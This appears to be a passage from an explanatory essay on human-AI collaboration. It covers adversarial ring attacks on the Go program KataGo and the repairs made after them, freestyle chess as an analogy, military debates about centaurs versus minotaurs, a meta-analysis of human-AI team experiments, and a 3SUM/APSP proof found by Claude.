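In February 2023, the Financial Times reported the wins of Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, who it said was one level below the top amateur rank. He studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He had to get the program to form a ring, surround the ring, and make its capture certain before the program defended it. He also needed enough territory elsewhere for the capture to decide the game.

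Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that someone outside the team had set up. It was the strongest program available on KGS at the time. According to the team's page *Human games*, he also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the program still had enough points to win. He also beat JBXKata005 after giving it a nine-stone head start. Wang and colleagues estimate that a professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone, human or machine.

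The method also worked on other programs. Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and other players used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The attacking program, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, while Pelrine won six of nine. The comparison is rough because Leela Zero searched up to ten times as far in its games against the program. Still, Pelrine could apply the general idea to a new opponent, while the program kept predicting KataGo's replies even against Leela Zero.

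### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022 Wu began using positions with rings to start a small share of KataGo's practice games, 0.08% at first. By May 2023 the original attacker could hardly win, even when KataGo searched very little. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired versions. The retrained attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

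Tseng and colleagues tested three kinds of repair. The first was Wu's continuing practice with rings. For the second, they trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds, so that KataGo faced a new attack each time. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from neighbouring points step by step, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new attackers against the repaired programs.

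| Program under attack | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no repair | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |
| Transformer network | Not reported | 78% at 65,536 |

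The attackers differed in how they had trained, so the rise from 47% to 75% does not mean that KataGo became easier to beat. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to the earlier attackers, but it lost far more often to an attacker it had not trained against. The new rings looked much like the old ones to a person, and the same defence worked against all of them.

Another attacker found a flaw that did not involve rings. It got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating positions prevented KataGo from taking stones back. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but rarely worked when KataGo searched much further.

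Pelrine could still win after the repairs, though sometimes with more difficulty. One new ring attack took him more than 20 attempts against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. With a larger ring, he beat the same version at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He found the transformer network the easiest of the repaired programs to beat, even at 65,536 visits.

Wu said in a later interview with Go Magic, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, because rings can combine with other features of a position in too many ways for training examples to cover them all. The newest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results do not show how often an attacker would beat KataGo in 2026.

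Shin Jinseo's handicap match in July 2026 does not show this either. Press accounts of his two wins describe him protecting his head start, not trapping a ring of stones. Before the deciding game, he said he would avoid fights and secure territory, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

### Who found the weakness

Programmers already knew that Go programs misjudged rings. Wu wrote that he had tested ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero a couple of years before the attack and found that they had great trouble with them. But rings are rare in ordinary games, so the fault seemed to matter little. (For the same reason, it should hardly affect the studies that used KataGo to grade professionals' moves.)

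Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before, although professionals and many amateurs had used KataGo since 2019. Pelrine learned from the attacking program that an opponent could produce a ring in almost every game and win with it. The case is therefore good evidence that people can understand and use a superhuman program's weakness once they have seen it, but weaker evidence that they would have found it by themselves.

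### Would a human partner have noticed in time?

Pelrine played against KataGo, not with it, so his wins do not measure a human contribution as defined here. To help KataGo, a partner would have had to notice that its ring was in danger and overrule it while the ring could still be saved.

Tseng and colleagues judge, from assessing the positions rather than from an experiment, that an amateur could find the right defence "virtually 100% of the time". Their judgement assumes that an all-knowing observer chooses when to ask the person for a move, because they thought it often unrealistic to expect people to anticipate a program's failures. Finding the right move when asked is much easier than noticing, during a long game, that the program needs help.

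In the game described above, a partner would have had plenty of time, because KataGo made more than 50 moves between the start of the encirclement and its last chance. But KataGo's estimate would usually have shown that it was winning easily. In a sample of 25 lost games, the last chance came an average of about six moves before the capture. In another 25, with KataGo searching much further, the average was about eight. A partner who waited for KataGo's estimate to collapse would often have been too late.

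Trust in the program could also have kept a partner from acting. In its report on Shin Jinseo's match, 羊城晚报 says that when a program leaves a weak group undefended, human opponents are almost certain it has an answer. A partner who reasoned this way would have assumed the ring was safe because KataGo neglected it. Wu adds that such shapes can also mislead people at first, though they usually learn the idea quickly once someone explains it. A partner who had seen Pelrine's games would therefore have had a much better chance than one who had not.

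A false alarm here would have done little harm, unlike a wrong decision to overrule the engine in the earlier calculation about disagreements. KataGo was usually far ahead, so an unnecessary defensive move would have given up only a few points of a large lead. Such moves seem to have helped one of KataGo's early versions. At one stage of training, the attacker was winning consistently against later versions but less and less often against the early one. The team's expert found no sign that the early version recognised the traps. It seemed to just play more defensive moves when it was ahead, and some of them happened to save its stones.

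How much a partner could help depends mainly on the opponent. KataGo won only 2.7% of its games against the attacker at 4,096 visits. A partner who rescued half of the lost games would raise that to about 51%. Now suppose KataGo loses one game in 1,000 against ordinary opponents because it misjudges a ring. The same partner would save one game in 2,000, but would cancel that gain if they lost one other game in 2,000 by wrongly overruling KataGo.

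Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tseng and colleagues tested KataGo with a human partner who could overrule it. A fair test would mix games against the attacker with ordinary games, so that the partner did not know when to expect a trap. It would count the games partners lost by overruling KataGo as well as those they saved, and compare partners who knew about rings with partners who did not. It should also include a version of KataGo with a simple added program that detects surrounded rings and makes KataGo defend them. If that version did as well as the informed partners, people would no longer have an advantage in handling this weakness during play.

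## Applying the lesson outside games, including to weapons

Between 2013 and 2015, an economist, a defence analyst and a US deputy secretary of defense cited freestyle chess as evidence that people would remain useful alongside very capable machines. By 2026, the head of an AI company was citing the same history as evidence that people's usefulness would not last. Each argument depends on how closely work or war resembles chess.

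### Tyler Cowen on work

In his 2013 book *Average is Over*, the economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess as an extended example to argue that high earners were getting better and better results from machine intelligence, while people who did not learn to use it had poor prospects. According to Commoncog's summary of the book, Cowen reasoned that the best freestyle teams beat the best programs through skills that differ from a grandmaster's. Team members had to trust the machine, absorb a lot of information and quickly weigh the evaluations of several programs. He concluded that operators improve on the machine only above a certain level of skill, and that those below it should not interfere with it.

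That level of skill rises as machines improve. In the earlier example of two-way decisions, a person who improves the decisions of a 90% accurate engine can worsen those of a 99% accurate one. A worker could therefore fall below the threshold without becoming less skilled.

In *What are humans still good for?*, a November 2013 post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen listed four ways a person could help an engine: steering its search, noticing where programs disagreed and making them look again, managing the clock, and preparing a trap in an opening that the opposing engine was known to play. He expected steering, clock management and traps to become harder as programs improved. Programs would still disagree, but people would have to look deeper to find the disagreements, and would find it harder to know which program to trust once none had obvious faults.

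He also thought that the human contribution depended on time. Some players on a computer-chess forum believed that people no longer helped at 90 minutes per game but still did at a day per move. They were probably a little early about the faster games, since centaurs still led engines by about 40 rating points at roughly that speed in 2014. Cowen drew a lesson for employment from the forum discussion. Someone might help a program read medical scans for thirteen years, need more time each year to improve on it, and then add nothing. Economists call this zero marginal product, and Cowen noted that a person's marginal product could also become negative.

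### The 2005 result at the Pentagon

Military writers took up the comparison in 2015. An article from NDU Press (2015), the publisher of the US National Defense University, used Kasparov's Advanced Chess to argue that the real contest was between computers and people helped by computers. Paul Scharre, a former infantryman at the think tank Center for a New American Security, developed the argument further in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (2015). He reasoned that machines outperform people in narrow tasks that need speed and precision, but are "brittle", meaning that they fail, often badly, outside the conditions their makers planned for. People are slower but adapt to ambiguous situations. A team should therefore do better than either alone, as he believed it did in chess.

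Scharre expected machines to keep these limits "barring major advances" in methods such as neural networks, a condition that later versions of his argument often left out. A year after he wrote this, AlphaGo used neural networks to beat Lee Sedol.

Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, made the most prominent use of the chess result while promoting the third offset strategy, a plan to use AI and autonomous systems to stay ahead of Russia and China, which were acquiring precision weapons comparable to America's. According to Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* (2015), he told an audience that November that the amateurs' 2005 win was a bigger deal than Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov.

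A month later, in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), he used the win to explain human-machine collaboration, one of the strategy's five groups of technologies. He assumed that people supply strategic analysis while computers supply tactical accuracy. He also assumed that American personnel would use such systems better than the forces of authoritarian states, which he expected to distrust their own people and automate everything. In November he had also said that automated systems rely on old data, while a thinking adversary keeps changing strategy.

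Work thought some defensive systems must act without a person. He gave the example of Israel's Iron Dome, which has to decide within moments which incoming missiles would land on empty ground, and he said the same of cyber defence. Except in defence that must act at machine speed, he held that only humans should decide when to use lethal force. This is a separate claim from the one about who plays better chess.

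The 2005 result supports a weaker claim than Work wanted. ZackS's three opponents in the knockout were all people with engines, so beating them showed that weak players could defeat strong ones when both sides had machines, but not that the two amateurs improved on an engine playing alone. By the time Work spoke, engine-only entries had also won three of the later main tournaments. Jason Matheny, who directed the US intelligence agencies' research body IARPA, went further. Route Fifty's *Man-machine combo key to future Defense innovation* (2015) quotes him as saying that a mediocre player with a mediocre computer "can beat any grandmaster and any top-of-the-art chess computer". ZackS later finished 63rd and 54th, which is hard to reconcile with his claim.

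After Work's November speech, Scharre wrote in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (2015) that hybrid teams were the best in chess and would be the best in combat too. His 2016 article "Centaur Warfighting" made the argument at length. Its main example, as described in Sparrow and Henschke's *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), is a computer-controlled gun that shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. The gun can find and engage targets by itself, but US doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. Scharre recommended this arrangement wherever possible. He accepted that in faster combat people might only supervise the machine, able to intervene but not approving each shot.

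Writers on military AI kept using the centaur comparison after chess stopped providing evidence for it. *Weak Human, Strong Force* (Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues, 2022) applied advanced chess to military AI five years after the last large freestyle tournament. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) uses "centaur warfighting" for teams that combine machine precision with human situational awareness. The Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* extends the idea to senior officers who plan campaigns.

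Scharre gave up the claim about chess. In a June 2023 episode of the US Army War College's podcast *Conversations on Strategy*, he said that a person no longer adds value to a chess engine and "just gets in the way". He still wanted people to make some military decisions, but he now distinguished tasks where only performance matters from tasks that machines should not do, however well they perform them.

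### Minotaurs

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke think the centaur, with a human head on a horse's body, gives the wrong picture of who will be in charge. They expect more human-machine teams to resemble a minotaur, with a bull's head on a man's body, because the machine will make the decisions and people will carry them out.

Sparrow and Henschke's argument starts from the uneven progress of AI and robotics. Software can already combine data from drones, satellites and cameras to identify and rank targets. Robots still struggle to cross mud, clear a building or load artillery. It may therefore be easier to replace the officer who chooses a target than the soldiers who load the gun. Sparrow and Henschke think aerial drones have hidden this difference, because flying avoids most of the problems robots have on the ground.

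They find the same arrangement in civilian work. In Amazon's warehouses, software directs workers to each item they need to collect. Workers could not find the goods without it, because the system stores items wherever that saves time. Logistics software also assigns routes to many truck drivers and monitors how they drive.

People tend to trust a machine too much once it has proved generally reliable, and this automation bias should also lead soldiers to defer to it. A soldier may be right to defer, because the system can monitor more of the battlefield and overruling it could get people killed. Sparrow and Henschke conclude that soldiers would gradually come to treat the machine's advice as an order. They expect competition to complete the shift to machine control, since faster combat leaves people less time to decide, and an army that hands decisions to machines should beat one that does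 not.

On this view, Scharre's gun may already be a minotaur. If its operators almost never refuse to fire, their approval changes almost nothing. Records of how often they refused, and how often they were right to refuse, would show whether they contributed anything. Chess had a small version of the same problem. From the seventh PAL/CSS tournament on, entrants had to enter every move by hand, but an operator who always copied the engine did nothing except enter its moves.

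The chess record supports Sparrow and Henschke's argument for deference, since people who overrule a much stronger engine usually make the team worse. But it isn't evidence that machines will soon command troops better than officers do. Sparrow and Henschke acknowledge that machines do well in wargames partly because they can play so many of them, and that current simulations do not represent weapons, terrain and populations accurately enough. Their prediction also depends on robots continuing to lag behind. If robots caught up, armies might not need people to make decisions or carry them out.

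They call the contrast between centaurs and minotaurs overstated, because whether a team is one or the other depends on where one draws its boundary. An AI squad leader might command soldiers while a human officer commands the AI. In the podcast with Scharre, Sparrow compared this to a ride-hailing company, whose human managers run an algorithm that tells drivers where to go.

### A "centaur phase" in software

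In February 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applied the history of centaur chess to programming. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, he said that engineers and AI together currently did better than either alone, but that this period might be "very brief". He said that a person checking an engine's moves could once beat a person or an engine playing alone, but that engines had since overtaken such teams. He expected AI to disrupt entry-level office work within a few years.

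Cowen had made much the same prediction in 2013, though he gave no date. Chess shows that useful collaboration between people and machines can end, but not how long it will last in another field. That depends on how quickly the machines improve there and on what people still contribute. Amodei's company sells AI models for programming, so he is well placed to judge their progress but also has a commercial interest in what people believe about it.

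### How other work differs from chess

Unlike the rules of chess, laws, weapons and software tools change, and a system that learned under the old conditions may then make mistakes that an informed person would catch. AlphaZero solved only about 12% of difficult positions of an unfamiliar type after practising on another type, which suggests that the gaps in what a system has learned can be large. Where rules change, people should therefore remain useful for longer than in chess, at least until developers update the system, but only if they notice the change and adapt to it sooner than the machine does.

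Every chess game also has an undisputed result, which an engine can learn from. Few strategic or political decisions do, so machines should improve at them more slowly and people should be able to contribute for longer. But without such results, it is also harder to tell when people no longer help. Freestyle players could compare centaurs with engines and see the gap close. A ministry that approves or rejects an AI's recommendations may never find out which of its decisions made matters worse, and could keep a harmful procedure for years.

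Opportunities to practise differ just as much. An engine can play millions of games against itself, but nobody can repeat a war to see whether another plan would have worked. This should delay the point at which machines command better than people. Programming is closer to chess because a computer can test new code automatically as often as its developers like. People should therefore stop contributing to passing those tests sooner than they stop contributing to command. People need practice too. Sparrow warned that generals who relied on machines might lose the skills needed to take over again, which would end their contribution sooner.

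The time available for each decision can shorten or extend the period in which people are useful to an AI. In 2013 Cowen thought people had long been useless to an engine in games of 30 or 60 seconds. Missile defence leaves even less room for human judgement. In *Dota 2*, a computer strategy game, a player has about 20,000 opportunities to act, compared with roughly 80 moves in a chess game, according to War on the Rocks, a defence website. Scharre said developers slow their programs down in such games because they would otherwise win through speed alone. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said war might also become too fast for people, perhaps after several decades. Decisions that take months, such as which weapons to buy, leave people much more time to check an AI's advice than any tournament did.

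Work saw an enemy's ability to adapt in war as a reason to keep people involved. But chess players adapt too, and the centaurs who prepared against Mission Control and akhtar won because those engines were predictable. The rings that defeated superhuman Go programs are a stronger example, since an opponent can repeatedly cause a mistake that would otherwise be rare. A human partner should therefore stay useful for longer when opponents deliberately search for weaknesses, provided that the partner recognises the attack in time. An adversary can also target the partner, for instance by forcing decisions too fast for a person to follow. Where nobody is trying to cause mistakes, as in reading a medical scan, this reason for keeping a human partner largely disappears.

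Chess players also agree that the aim is to win, but in most other decisions people disagree about what counts as a good result. A commander may have to weigh the chance of taking a town against the lives of soldiers and civilians, and a machine can't learn from practice how much weight each should get. People can keep making that choice long after they have stopped improving the machine's predictions, so this part of their role should last longer than any part they had in chess.

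These differences should have opposite effects in Amodei's own example. Automatic tests and almost unlimited practice should shorten the period in which engineers improve the code itself, but the need for someone to decide what the code is for should last longer, because some customers do not know what they want or want incompatible things.

### Experiments outside games

The main evidence from other tasks is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which combined 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. For each effect, they compared the human-AI team with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. A positive number in the table means the team beat both.

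| Group of results | Team's lead over the better member, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All results | −0.23 |
| The person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| Tasks of making a decision | −0.27 |
| Tasks of creating content | +0.19 |

For the chess analogy, what matters most is whether the people or the AI did better alone. Adding the AI usually helped when the people were better, but adding people usually worsened the AI's results when the AI was better. If scores followed a bell curve, a loss of 0.54 standard deviations would put the average team at about the 29th percentile of the AI's results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to accept the machine's answer. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a weak partner had to choose almost perfectly to help a strong engine.

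The losses may be somewhat exaggerated. Each experiment measures the person and the AI with some error, and the higher of the two scores tends to be an overestimate. Comparing the team with that score makes losses look larger and gains look smaller, so this bias cannot explain why teams did better when the person was the stronger member.

The result for creating content is less certain than the others. Only about a tenth of the effects came from these tasks, and the estimated gain was not statistically significant. Creating text or images may still suit collaboration better than choosing between fixed answers, because a person can keep the good parts of the machine's work and change the rest.

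Giving people the AI's explanations or its level of confidence did not make a significant difference. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein give one reason why collaboration with a machine may be difficult. People in human teams talk to one another to find out who is better at what, which is impossible with a neural network that cannot explain itself. Current language models can at least hold such a conversation. The experiments ended in 2023, so they provide little evidence about whether talking to a newer model helps people decide when to overrule it.

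In the same researchers' larger collection from 2026, teams also did worse than their better member, and by a wider margin than in the earlier analysis. This does not show that collaboration has become less useful, because the two collections cover different tasks and systems.

Both analyses can include only tasks that researchers know how to score, such as diagnosing from a scan with a known answer. This excludes decisions such as whether a war is worth fighting. The evidence is therefore strongest for the tasks that most resemble chess. The people in these experiments were also usually new to the system, whereas Cramton and Stephen had studied their engines through thousands of games.

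### A proof found by Claude

Mathematics has a clear test of success, since a proof is either valid or not. A result from October 2026 shows what people can still do once a machine has found the answer. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives faster methods for two classic problems in computer science. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network.

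The textbook methods take time proportional to *n*² and *n*³. For decades nobody had lowered either exponent, and researchers had built a theory on the assumption that nobody could. Anthropic's AI model Claude refuted that assumption by discovering an algorithm. In the published version, the exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995.

The algorithm multiplies two long, thin matrices (tables of numbers) but computes only selected entries of the result. It breaks the multiplication into many small steps and skips those not needed for the selected entries. Earlier researchers had shown how to translate both problems into one of this kind because they wanted to prove that this problem was hard too. The same translations now turn a fast method for it into fast methods for many others. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, both specialists in the field, had tried similar approaches with other algebraic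 identities and failed. The published algorithm uses a 1981 identity that makes the unnecessary steps easier to leave out.

Claude made the main discovery when it found the algorithm, after the two specialist researchers' own attempts had failed. The researchers then worked to understand the algorithm, simplified and strengthened it, and derived further results. Claude verified the main results with Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The researchers' contribution is harder to measure, because there is no version that Claude simplified and extended alone to compare with theirs.

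The value of their work also depends on what the result is for. Ignoring the algorithm's enormous fixed overhead, cutting the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 speeds up 3SUM by a factor of *n*^0.0008. Halving the running time would require a list of 2^1250 numbers, or about 10^376, and nobody will use the method at that size. For now, it is useful mainly for what people can learn from it, so a clear explanation is very valuable.

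Working with Claude, Alman and Vassilevska Williams found algorithms with slightly better exponents and left them out of the paper because they were much more complicated. That would be a human error if only the exponent mattered, as only winning matters in chess, but they also wanted other researchers to understand the proof. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* appeared the same month, so the first paper evidently could be simplified further.

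An AI might explain the result as well as the authors did. To test this, researchers could give some readers the authors' version and others one Claude wrote alone, then ask both groups to apply the idea to a new problem. The comparison would measure how much the human contribution helps readers understand the idea, which a proof checker cannot measure.

### Reasons for keeping a person in charge

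Most arguments for human control of weapons do not depend on people making better decisions than machines. Big Think's *Former Pentagon Official Has an Idea* describes two roles that Scharre gave the human in a centaur, a fail-safe if the machine broke down and a moral compass for it. Chess results are relevant to the fail-safe role, which requires recognising the machine's mistakes, but not to the moral one, because choosing a chess move raises no moral questions.

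Whether a human veto is useful can also depend on the goal. Suppose an air-defence system wrongly aims at a friendly aircraft in one of every 1,000 engagements. A human operator catches half of these mistakes but also blocks 2% of the justified shots. Over 2,000 engagements, the operator prevents one friendly shoot-down on average and lets about 40 real threats through. If the goal is to minimise the number of errors, the veto makes the system much worse. It is worth having only if shooting down a friendly aircraft is at least 40 times as bad as missing a threat. Experiments could measure the error rates, but someone has to decide how bad each error is.

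Responsibility is a different concern. Sparrow argued in earlier work that nobody could fairly be blamed if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, and that such weapons should therefore be illegal. Schieman disagrees, arguing in *The Soldier's Share* that the existing moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame for wrongful killings by these weapons. In their paper on minotaurs, Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to hold someone further up the chain of command responsible. These positions would not change if the weapon became more accurate than any soldier, though there would be fewer wrongful killings.

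Sparrow and Henschke also consider the objection that a machine treats soldiers as mere tools when it sends them into danger. They take the objection seriously but point out that human commanders do something similar, and that soldiers accept this when they enlist. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast with Sparrow and the researcher Paul Lushenko, Henschke asked what command by machines would mean for the legitimacy of military action. The public could stop consenting to the fighting even if machine command helped the army win more battles.

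Chess suggests that if a person can overrule a much better machine, some of their decisions will probably make the result worse. If they never overrule it, they may take the blame for decisions they did not influence. Approving whatever the machine proposes would satisfy a rule that a human must approve each strike, but it is a poor basis for holding that person responsible. It would be better for people to understand and check the machine's work before they accept responsibility for it, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams did for their paper. However, an operator facing an incoming missile does not have time to do this.

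For weapons that act quickly, people can make their decisions in advance. They can set the area in which a weapon may fire, the kinds of target it may attack and the conditions under which it must stop, much as an engine's owner configures it before a game. Sparrow was firmer about starting a war, which he thought nobody should do on a machine's decision. There is usually time to deliberate about going to war, and the choice involves what a country is willing to fight for as well as whether it would win.
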